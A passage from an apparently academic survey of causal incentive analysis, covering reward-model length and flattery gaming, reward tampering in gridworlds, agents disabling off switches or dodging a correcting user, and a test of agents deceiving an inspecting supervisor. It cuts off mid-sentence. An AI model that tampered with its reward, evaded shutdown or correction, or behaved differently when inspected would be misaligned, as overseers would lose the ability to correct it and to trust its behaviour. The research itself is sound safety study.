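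Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention fixes some effects of an action and asks whether the agent would still have a reason to take it. An agent that does $a$ intends to affect a set of variables $\mathbf{O}$ if some set $\mathbf{O}'$ containing them satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in \mathrm{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}[u(a') \text{ with } \mathbf{O}' \text{ as it would be under } a],$$

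and no smaller part of $\mathbf{O}'$ does. Here $u$ is the agent's utility and $\mathrm{REF}(a)$ is a reference set of alternative actions.

The larger set $\mathbf{O}'$ allows for agents with several motives. In one example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. If Louis wants both of them dead, he might still plant the bomb even if one death were certain anyway, so neither death passes the test alone, but the two pass together. If he wants only Rufus dead, the requirement that no smaller set will do excludes Sibella's death, which is a side effect.

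Under this definition, the polarising recommender surprisingly intends to affect clicks but not opinion. With the original click rates, the polarising post earns 0.70 from the user it has polarised. If the user were certain to be polarised anyway, the apolitical post would earn only 0.45, so the system would still choose the polarising one. Fixing clicks would make the two posts equally good, whether or not opinion were also fixed.

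Suppose instead that polarised users also click on 0.70 of apolitical posts. Once polarisation is guaranteed, the apolitical post is just as good, so the recommender does intend to affect opinion. Yet in both versions the control incentive is present, and the recommender shows the polarising post only because that post changes the user. The control incentive is therefore the safer warning sign here for a designer who wants to detect manipulation.

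Whether an agent intends a result can also depend on the reference set, the alternatives with which its action is compared. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. They suggest comparing an action with the default, and sometimes also with what society regards as the moral choice, so a social norm can help determine which results count as intended.

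Ward and colleagues build on this definition but apply it to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Suppose a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who would certainly die without surgery, and the patient dies anyway. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death. Similarly, when a recommender's user falls asleep with a video playing, the system gets its watch time but did not intentionally cause it, because whatever it had recommended would have kept playing.

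A control incentive is coarser than an intention, since it attaches to a whole variable, such as survival or watch time, and concerns optimal policies. Intention concerns the reasons for the policy the agent actually follows, and it can single out one value of the variable in one set of circumstances. Because both have the same graphical criterion, the diagram can't show this difference. Farquhar and colleagues define intentional influence more loosely, as influencing a variable that the agent has an incentive over. By that definition, the recommender polarises its user intentionally in both versions of the example.

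Side effects can be harmful too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a separate *degree of blameworthiness* that does not depend on intention. It measures how much more likely an action made an outcome than an alternative would have, with a reduction if the alternative was more burdensome for the agent. Someone who pulls the lever in the original trolley problem is fully blameworthy for the one death without intending it. The redesigned recommender would also get the maximum score for polarising a neutral user who likes polarising posts, assuming that the apolitical post is no more burdensome to show. Ward and colleagues' definition captures *direct intent*, but lawyers also recognise *indirect intent*, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intended.

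### Missing incentives

Sometimes the problem is that the agent lacks an incentive it should have. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a shutdown button, for which designers may want an AI system to have a response incentive. Similarly, a recommender rewarded only for clicks might have no reason to obey a moderator's order to stop showing certain posts. This case involves neither a delicate variable nor an intention to do harm, and a designer who looked only for unwanted control incentives would miss the problem.

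In other systems, the response incentive is itself the fault. The system that estimates accident risk, for example, might respond to race through people's addresses. Everitt and colleagues prove that if there is a response incentive on a sensitive attribute such as race, every optimal policy is *counterfactually unfair*, meaning it would have treated some people differently if that attribute had been different. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades partly from their high school, which depends on race. Withholding the school's name from the predictor removes the incentive.

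The same graphical criterion applies to race and to the shutdown button. The diagram shows the path to the decision, but whether to protect or cut that path is a value judgement for the designer.

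## Gaming a reward through features that do not cause the goal

Specification gaming often starts when designers correctly observe that a measurable feature correlates with what they want, and reward the feature. If the two correlate only because something else causes both, an agent can produce the feature without achieving the goal, even without tampering with the reward function. The designers' causal mistake is to assume that a feature that predicts the goal when they observe it will still predict the goal when the agent intervenes on it.

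### Causal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four kinds. In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing the cases with the highest proxy value also selects for noise. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention breaks the relation between proxy and goal. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with different goals causes the failure.

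Selecting on a test score differs from intervening on it. A college that admits the pupils with the highest scores gets some who were merely lucky, but high scores still indicate learning. A teacher who changes the scores destroys that connection. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *metric manipulation*. The teacher could also intervene somewhere between learning and the score, for example by filling in the answers on the exam paper, or act on a shared cause. If two tests both depend on general test-taking skill, drilling that skill raises both scores but leaves them less correlated.

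Causal Goodhart can occur even when the environment is well understood. For example, a planner may know exactly how wind speed varies across a region, but building many windmills there will still slow the wind. Collecting more data before construction would not prevent this.

In reinforcement learning, the designer sets the reward and the agent intervenes. Manheim and Garrabrant call this arrangement a *cobra effect*, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The boat in the lagoon fits the pattern, since hitting the same targets raised its score without moving it towards the finish. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that learning that ignores the causal structure makes the proxy and the true goal diverge.

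### Gaming and improvement

People also adapt to the rules used to judge them. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game in which one party chooses a classifier and the people it classifies respond. The aim is a classifier that stays accurate despite their gaming. Organisations such as credit scorers often keep their classifiers secret for fear that people will game them. Secrecy offers little protection in reinforcement learning, because the agent receives a reward for each attempt during training.

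However, some adaptation is welcome. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants respond by contributing more. The same data could fit two causal graphs. In one, contributing makes people better engineers, so the rule improves applicants. In the other, skill leads people to contribute but contributing does not build skill, so the company gets more contributions from equally skilled applicants.

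To define the difference, let $x$ be a person's features, $Y$ the quality that the company cares about, and $\Delta(x,f)$ the features the person adopts in response to classifier $f$, after weighing the benefit against the cost. The improvement that $f$ incentivises is

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{X:=\Delta(x,f)} \mid X=x\big] - \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

The first term is the counterfactual quality that people who started with features $x$ would have after changing them. Miller and colleagues say that $f$ incentivises improvement if $I(f)$ is positive and gaming otherwise.

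A classifier can incentivise improvement even if it uses only features that have no effect on $Y$. Suppose practice causes skill, skill causes contributions, and the company counts only contributions. If raising contributions takes less total effort with practice than without it, applicants will practise, and their skill will rise. Whether applicants game a proxy therefore depends on how much effort each action takes as well as on the graph. For a language model, adding words is usually much easier than finding another relevant fact.

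Miller and colleagues also prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that incentivise improvement can work out the direction of causal arrows. Suppose a procedure takes data and how hard each feature is to change, and returns a rule that incentivises improvement or reports that none exists. A designer knows that an arrow connects contributions and skill but not which way it points. The designer names skill as the quality to improve and specifies that people can change only their contributions. The arrow points from contributions to skill if the procedure returns a rule, and from skill to contributions if it reports that none exists. Repeating this for each arrow gives the direction of all of them.

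The proof assumes that wherever there is an arrow, some intervention on the cause raises the effect on average. This assumption fails, for example, when the cause is multiplied by a random factor that averages zero, because no setting of the cause then changes the effect's average.

A designer generally can't determine the direction of every causal arrow from observational data, so rewarding only improvement requires causal assumptions or experiments. Miller and colleagues stress that the task is still possible. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes later methods that assume part of the causal structure or learn about it through indirect experiments.

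### What a reward model learns from length

A language model trained on human feedback is in the same position as the job applicant. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict the choice. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the reward model gives the answers scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ and predicts that people prefer the first with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Developers then either train the language model to get high scores or use best-of-$n$, in which the model writes $n$ answers and they keep the one with the highest score.

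Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length to illustrate causal Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be both better and longer. The reward model may therefore learn to use length as a sign of quality, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. The same can happen with style, for instance if answers with more to say also use more headings. The graph changes when a language model starts writing for the score:

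| Variable | Parents in the rated data | Parents under optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | none in the graph | the language model's decision |
| Quality | informativeness | informativeness |
| Length | informativeness | informativeness and the decision |
| Style | informativeness | informativeness and the decision |
| Human rating | quality | quality |
| Reward model's score | quality, length and style | quality, length and style |

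Length has an arrow to the reward model's score but no directed path to the human rating. The diagram therefore contains a path from the decision through length to the score, so it admits a control incentive on length.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Every useful point in an answer adds 1 to its quality and takes 100 words, and raters report quality exactly. Style plays no part. Let $k$ be the number of useful points and $L$ the number of words. Consider the reward models

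$$r = w\,k + (1-w)\,\frac{L}{100}, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1.$$

Since $L = 100k$ in the rated data, all of these models predict every rating perfectly, so the data cannot show which value of $w$ is right.

Suppose training produces $w = 0.5$, and the language model has only three useful points to make about a question. A plain 300-word answer scores 3. Adding 300 words of padding raises the score to 4.5, but a human would still rate the answer 3. In the rated data, 600-word answers averaged a rating of 6, but intervening to lengthen a three-point answer to 600 words does not add three more useful points.

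If readers also take off 0.2 for every 100 words of padding, the padded answer is worth only 2.4. The reward model could not have learned this penalty from the rated data, which contains no padded answers.

Gao and colleagues measured how optimisation affects a proxy and the goal it stands for. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised against a smaller model, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed the curve $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, which peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where $d$ measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original ones.

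They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, and expect causal Goodhart to act more like noise, making the gains smaller than the proxy suggests. The padding example fits this reading. Padding by itself leaves quality at 3, and quality falls only because readers dislike a kind of answer that was missing from the data. Removing the credit for length would prevent both problems here, but a causal correction would not necessarily prevent every such fall.

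### Correcting the scores of a finished reward model

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) corrects reward models without retraining them. The reward models score each step of a mathematical solution. A language model proposes next steps, and a search keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores. One step scored 0.973 even though it required $x$ to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible.

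In their causal graph, features $Z$ such as stock phrases affect both the reasoning $X$ and the score $Y$ that annotators give it. The path $X \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$ is a *backdoor path*, which makes $X$ and $Y$ correlate for reasons other than the effect of $X$ on $Y$. The standard correction averages over $Z$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)] = \sum_z P(z)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, z].$$

Suppose a step would score 0.9 with a stock phrase and 0.4 without it, and 30% of all steps contain the phrase. The corrected score is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.55$, whether or not this step contains the phrase.

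To find $Z$, Song and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the reward model's internal activity over more than 190,000 reasoning steps. A sparse autoencoder represents this activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then labelled the steps that were mathematically wrong but scored highly, and used a t-test to find features whose activity differed between these steps and the rest. For each new step, they set the chosen features to a range of values, recomputed the score for each value, and averaged the scores, weighting each by how common its value was.

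Song and colleagues tested the method with three language models and two reward models. Mean accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K. The correction lowered the scores of wrong but high-scoring steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly changed the scores of other steps. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect, which suggests that the choice of features matters. But they did not compare their method with any other remedy for reward hacking.

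The t-test also cannot show that a feature is a confounder. A feature might be common in high-scoring errors because it represents a difficult kind of algebra, and averaging over it would then remove information the reward model needs.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

CROME, a method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduced, changes the training data instead. It has four steps:

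1. A large language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred one in a new training pair.
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

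The padding example shows why the ties are useful. If a three-point answer of 300 words and a six-point answer of 600 words are both attached to a question they don't address, neither makes any useful points, so $k=0$ and their scores are $3(1-w)$ and $6(1-w)$. These are equal only if $w=1$, which gives length no credit. A rewritten pair is less informative because any positive $w$ puts it in the right order. For example, if a 300-word answer has three useful points and a worsened version of the same length has two, their scores differ by $w$.

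In training, a tied pair with score difference $\delta$ adds a loss of $-\tfrac12[\log\sigma(\delta)+\log\sigma(-\delta)]$, which is smallest when $\delta=0$. Srivastava and colleagues found that every version with ties beat the version that used only the rewritten pairs.

They trained on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the counterfactual answers. Their main test was RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. They compared CROME with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs to weaken spurious cues. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model and a pairwise reward model, accuracy was 81.22% for the ordinary model, 82.54% for RRM and 87.84% for CROME. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety and reasoning. On the difficult chat questions, CROME sometimes did worse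 than RRM, for example by 3.32 percentage points with a Bradley–Terry reward model and the same base model.

CROME also did better than the other reward models on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that preserve an answer's meaning. When each reward model chose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice in 44.79% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.88%, and judged the rest to be ties. So the benefit extends to choosing answers, although GPT-4 is also a language model and could share some of the biases under test.

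### Separating the prompt's intention from artifacts

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the causes of an answer into the intention behind the prompt and artifacts unrelated to that intention, such as a wordy style. Its method, CARP, estimates how well an answer reflects the intention by trying to reconstruct the prompt from the answer.

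They collected four answers to each of 20,000 prompts. A decoder learned to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of each answer. Because the four answers respond to the same prompt in different styles, the decoder does best by relying on what they have in common. Its squared error, $s$, is lower for answers that reflect the prompt better. When people choose answer $c$ over answer $d$, the reward model trains on the loss

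$$-\log\sigma\big((r_c-r_d)+\lambda(s_c-s_d)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. In effect, this subtracts $\lambda s$ from the score that ordinary training would give an answer.

Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 answers that people had preferred, each paired with a rewrite that was either longer or more flattering. The original had the lower error in 87.7% of pairs. When they compared preferred answers with rejected ones, the preferred answer had the lower error in only 48.7% of pairs, about what chance would give. They conclude that $s$ adds information that human preferences do not contain. The near-chance result also means that $s$ on its own cannot identify the better answer.

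They then tested the full reward model on two versions of the same helpful answer, one long and one short. The ordinary model's accuracy was only 24.6%, because it usually favoured the longer version. CARP's was 48.0%, close to the 50% expected of a model that ignores length. CARP had a smaller effect on the answers users would see. When the reward models chose the best of eight answers, CARP raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.31% to 49.94%, and the unadjusted rate did not change.

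The RewardBench results for CROME and CARP are:

| Method and base model | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Causal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROME, Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |
| CROME, Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 |
| CARP, Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | 83.22 | 85.93 | 86.83 |
| CARP, Gemma-2-2B, Bradley–Terry | 72.46 | 75.51 | 74.54 |

The two teams used different training data and averaged the categories differently, so only comparisons within a row are fair. CARP scores less than one point higher than RRM with the larger base model, and lower than RRM with the smaller one. Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM to a reward model that does not naturally handle ties, which may have affected RRM's results.

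### When the causal assumptions are wrong

All three methods rely on causal knowledge from outside the ratings, as the theorem on improvement would suggest. Song and colleagues know which mathematical steps are wrong. CROME uses a language model's list of attributes, and CARP assumes that a good answer reflects the intention behind the prompt.

CARP's assumption fails for harmful requests, where the right answer may be a refusal. Lu and colleagues report that safety accuracy fell from 89.73% to 88.24% with the larger base model and from 83.24% to 79.05% with the smaller one. Accuracy fell even though they switched the correction off when a preferred answer strayed too far from the prompt. They also warn that CARP may reward an answer that is on topic but false.

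CROME depends on having the right list of attributes. If the list omits honesty about uncertainty, none of the rewritten pairs will be designed to teach it. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, writing the list and the counterfactuals, and CROME still scored higher than RRM (85.15% to 82.53%). This suggests the method doesn't need the strongest model, but both models could still omit the same attribute.

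In their theoretical analysis, the error in an idealised reward model grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. This result assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. They acknowledge that, in practice, making an answer clearer can also change its length.

A more basic problem arises when length actually causes higher ratings. Suppose raters add 0.5 points for every 100 words of padding because long answers impress them. They now give the three-point answer with 300 words of padding a 4.5, although it is no more useful than before. An experiment that randomly padded answers would confirm that length raises ratings. A reward model that perfectly captured what causes the ratings would therefore reward padding, and the language model would learn to add it.

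Gao and colleagues distinguish this gap between ratings and what people want from the gap between a reward model and the ratings. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. (An agent might also deliberately influence its raters, which a later section covers.) CROME's ties could still reduce the credit for length, because researchers assign the ties without asking raters. But this works only because someone has decided that length should not count, and the original ratings would still favor it.

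Flattery is harder to exclude. A user who asks whether their business plan is good may rate an answer highly if it praises the plan. Praise is on topic, so CARP is unlikely to penalize it, and CROME would reward it if "encouraging" were on the list of attributes. Knowing whether the praise helped would require evidence of what happened to the business, which the rating does not provide.

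## Tampering with the reward function

A reward model that gives no credit for padding doesn't help if the agent can replace it. An implemented reward function is typically a program on a computer near the agent, and an agent with access to that computer could raise its reward by changing the program. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player execute arbitrary code through the right sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to maximise its score directly. In a hypothetical example, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer designs an update that installs a reward function that always gives the maximum reward.

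A designer could isolate or encrypt the reward function to prevent tampering. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter do not expect such defences to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them. They propose changing the agent's objective so that the agent has nothing to gain from tampering.

### A decision process with a modifiable reward function

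The model of tampering in the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues has a node at each time step for the implemented reward function, $\Theta_t$, and a node $\Theta_*$ for the intended one. From one step to the next, the implemented function changes with probability

$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t).$$

The old function $\Theta_t$ appears here because a program normally stays the same. The intended function appears because the user's corrections depend on what the user wants. The state and the action appear because the agent can trigger a correction, prevent one or edit the program directly.

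In a diagram with three time steps, the agent's first action can change the reward function and so affect the second reward ($A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$). The change can persist and affect the third reward too ($A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$). The agent can also move to a place where the function will change one step later ($A_1 \to S_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$). The diagram therefore admits a control incentive on the later reward functions, but an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward would gain nothing by tampering.

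Calling an action tampering requires first deciding which part of the world is the reward function. In an ordinary Markov decision process, stepping on a tile that changes a number is an action like any other.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues follow this incentive through the version of their rocks-and-diamonds world that includes a user. The grid contains one diamond, two rocks and a goal area in the top right corner. Two tiles on the left edge hold the reward parameters $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{diamond}}$, and the observed reward at each step is

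$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The reward parameters should be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start reversed. The user corrects both when the agent steps onto the user's tile. Each step onto a parameter tile switches that parameter between −1 and +1. The user is directly below the agent's starting position, and a wall blocks the way to the right, so the agent must either cross the user's tile or take a detour of two extra moves.

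A standard agent maximises observed reward, so it does best with both parameters at +1. The quickest way to set them this way takes four moves. The agent walks down over the user's tile, and the user corrects the parameters. It then walks to the rock tile and switches the rock parameter back to +1, keeping only the half of the correction that raises its reward. Finally, it pushes everything into the goal area. If all three objects fit, the observed reward is 1 + 2 = 3 per step and the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. An agent that did nothing would have earned an intended reward of 0.

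An agent can increase its observed reward by tampering even if the designers got the reward function right. DeepMind's *AI safety gridworlds*, a collection of test environments, includes a 2019 variant with one diamond, three rocks and no user. The reward parameters start with their correct values. An agent that leaves them unchanged can earn an observed and intended reward of 1 per step. If it changes the rock parameter to +1 and moves all four objects into the goal area, its observed reward rises to 4 per step and its intended reward falls to −2.

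### Scoring the future with the current reward function

According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem. In 2007 he was designing agents that could change any part of their own code, including the reward function. His solution was to have the agent predict the outcome of each plan and score those predictions with its current reward function. Several researchers later discussed the same idea, and *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) includes a diagram of it.

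At time $k$, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where $m$ is the last time step. A current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Only the subscript on $\Theta$ has changed. The effect is easy to see in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the agent starts with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds:

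| Plan | Reward per step under the function installed later | Reward per step under the function at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Set both parameters to +1 and gather everything | 3 | 1 |
| Leave the parameters alone and gather the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Accept the correction and gather the diamond | 1 | −1 |

A standard agent compares the plans by the middle column and tampers, while a current-reward-function agent compares them by the last column. The current-reward-function agent gains nothing from the diamond, so it would lose a point per step by carrying out the standard agent's plan.

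In the new sum, the reward depends only on future states and on $\Theta_k$. $\Theta_k$ already has its value when the agent chooses $A_k$, so no path leads from the action to the function. Later functions can still change, but they have no arrows into the rewards the agent is maximising. The current function still has value of control, since the agent could score 3 per step if that function also gave +1 for diamonds. But it has no control incentive, because the agent acts too late to affect it.

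Such an agent must be able to compute the reward for states that have not occurred, which Everitt and colleagues call *query access* to the reward function. They expect that most agents with a predictive model could be converted fairly easily, and that those without one would be harder to convert. Their experiment nevertheless used an agent without a predictive model. It learned separate value estimates for rocks and for diamonds in the goal area, and the current parameters determined which of the two it maximised. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper and collected more observed reward. The current-reward-function agent did not tamper and was much better at collecting diamonds. However, the reward function was correct at the start, so the experiment did not test whether the agent would accept a correction.

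### When the objective changes

An agent that always uses its current reward function may undo its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area, have its reward function corrected, and then push the rocks out again to make room for the diamond. Such behaviour is *time-inconsistent*. How the agent treats its reward function depends on whether it accounts for this inconsistency when it plans.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent that does so *TI-considering*, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. In its diagram, each time step has a separate agent. Agent 1 chooses $A_1$ to maximise the rewards that $\Theta_1$ assigns, and agent 2 observes $\Theta_2$ and chooses $A_2$ to maximise the rewards that $\Theta_2$ assigns. This creates a new path,

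$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1,$$

where $R_3^1$ is the third reward as scored by $\Theta_1$. The later function no longer affects this reward directly, but it does affect what the agent will do next. Agent 1 can therefore gain by making sure that agent 2 continues its work.

Under the three assumptions discussed below, the only incentive a TI-considering agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would protect their reward functions for this reason. "Preserve" here allows changes as long as every policy that is optimal under the new function is also optimal under the old one. For example, the agent would have no reason to resist an update that doubled both parameters. The agent can find its best plan by working backwards from the last time step, so that at each earlier step it knows how it would later act under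 every possible reward function.

In the grid, this agent takes the two-move detour around the user, stays off the parameter tiles and gathers the rocks. It never edits its reward function, but the designers trusted the reward on the condition that the agent didn't avoid the user, so the agent is still tampering by the paper's definition.

A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its current reward function will never change. Its diagram has only one agent, which chooses both $A_1$ and $A_2$ to maximise the rewards that $\Theta_1$ assigns. No arrow runs from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$, so no path leads from $\Theta_2$ to any reward, and the agent has no incentive to influence the reward function. The third state in this diagram is hypothetical, because the agent will actually choose its second action using whatever reward function is in place by then.

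At the start, the TI-ignoring agent plans to gather rocks. Its shortest route leads over the user's tile, and it has no reason to take the detour. The user corrects the parameters. At the next step, the agent scores its plans with the corrected function and goes for the diamond instead. With the objects in this grid, the three agents end up as follows:

| Agent | Rock parameter | Diamond parameter | In the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
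|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1 | +1 | one diamond, two rocks | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | +1 | −1 | two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | −1 | +1 | one diamond | 1 | 1 |

Only the agent with the lowest observed reward does the task. The TI-considering agent does even worse than the standard agent by the intended measure, because it protects a reward function that was already wrong. Protecting a correct function would be useful. If a parameter tile lay on the shortest route to the diamond, for example, a TI-considering agent would walk around it, but a TI-ignoring agent might step on it and then start avoiding diamonds. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between these two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

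The TI-ignoring agent succeeds here partly because of where the user stands. It does not avoid corrections, but it does not seek them either. If the user had stood in a far corner, the agent would have gathered the rocks and earned an intended reward of −2. In their progress report on causal influence diagrams, Everitt and colleagues name the lack of an incentive to learn as a cost of designs that use the current reward function. (Agents that infer the reward function from user data do have such an incentive, and are the subject of the next section.)

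### What the diagrams leave out

These results depend on three assumptions, each of which removes certain arrows from the diagrams. Everitt and colleagues say these would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling.

The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. In the diagram, no arrow runs from $\Theta_t$ to a later state. The function is not private if others can inspect it, and the agent may then change it to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate. For example, a gatekeeper might open the goal area only to agents with the correct parameters. A TI-ignoring agent whose current parameters reward gathering rocks would change them to get in, because it plans as if it would go on gathering rocks afterwards. After the change, it would gather the diamond instead, because it would plan its next step with the new parameters.

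The reward functions must also be *uninformative* about what will happen in the world:

$$P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t, \Theta_1,\ldots,\Theta_t) = P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t).$$

This rules out arrows from the intended function $\Theta_*$ to the states. If users who want diamonds also tend to clear rocks away, a user's corrections to the reward function help the agent predict where the rocks will be. A TI-considering agent might then change its reward function just to see how the user reacts. A TI-ignoring agent would not, because it plans as if it would never observe the later functions.

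Finally, the reward function must be *state-based*, meaning that it depends only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in place. If it also gave extra reward whenever the rock parameter was +1, the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to reward would return. Both kinds of agent could then gain by avoiding the user so that the parameter stayed at +1.

All three assumptions must hold for a TI-considering agent's only incentive to be preserving its reward function. For a TI-ignoring agent, having no incentive at all requires only privacy and a state-based function. Everitt and colleagues accept that these conditions often won't hold fully, and recommend judging case by case how far they fail and with what consequences. Even if they hold, the agent may game a badly specified function, as the TI-considering agent does when it gathers rocks.

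### Learning algorithms and interruption

The idea of ignoring future changes comes from research on interruption. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms ignore interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy. DeepMind (2017) tested two deep reinforcement learning agents in a gridworld with an off switch. A2C learned to disable the switch, while Rainbow DQN went directly to the goal.

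An agent might disable the switch because doing so raises its expected reward. In the version in DeepMind's code, the agent walks through a corridor to a goal that gives a reward of 50, and every step subtracts 1. One tile of the corridor has a 50% chance of triggering an interruption, which freezes the agent until the episode ends after 100 steps. The direct route takes eight moves, so the total reward is 42 if the agent gets through and −100 if it freezes, an average of −29. A detour to a button that disables the interruption adds four moves and guarantees 38.

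Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that whether an algorithm is *on-policy* or *off-policy* does not predict how it will respond to having its actions modified. DeepMind's researchers had suspected that this distinction explained why the two agents behaved differently. On-policy algorithms learn the value of their current behaviour, while off-policy algorithms can learn the value of another policy, such as the best one. Langlois and Everitt extended the Markov decision process with a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the agent actually performs action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Because this probability can depend on the whole policy, the model covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's behaviour in other states before letting it act.

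An agent can respond to such a supervisor by changing the state of the world so that the supervisor has less control, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that the supervisor sees no reason to intervene. Langlois and Everitt used influence diagrams to work out which algorithms create an incentive for each response.

The algorithms differ in what they assume about future actions. Three of them store a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each step, they move this number towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state:

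| Algorithm | How it values the next state | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best action available there | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | By an action drawn from the agent's own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the action the agent actually performs | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Not at all (compares policies by total reward) | Yes | No |

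Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but leaves the switch alone, just as Q-learning does. If an interruption makes the agent stand still when its policy was to go left, Q-learning updates its estimate for standing still. Its estimate for going left remains what that action would be worth without interruptions. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the best policy for a world without any interference, provided that the agent performs every action in every state infinitely often. (For Virtual Sarsa, exploration must also fade out.)

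Algorithms that ignore interruptions also ignore damage to the agent's ability to carry out its chosen actions. In the Whisky-Gold gridworld, a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal gives a small reward. In Langlois and Everitt's version, once the agent has drunk it, a random action replaces the chosen one 90% of the time. Algorithms that ignore interruptions drink the whisky anyway. A designer can avoid the problem by recording the action the agent chose instead of the one it performed, so that the algorithm learns that its choices have worse results after the whisky. This works only if the interference depends on the action chosen in the current state, so it doesn't help with a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

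The gridworld results agree with the theory, but individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies in the off-switch gridworld, probably because the learning rate was fixed. The numbers of runs and training steps given for the two gridworlds also differ between the paper's main text and its appendix.

A third environment tests whether an agent will deceive a supervisor. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and one time in ten it ends up in the other setting. The reward function has a flaw that the agent can exploit. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. When the agent enters reality, the supervisor first checks what it would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces it to abort, for a reward of −3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm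 produced the same policy:

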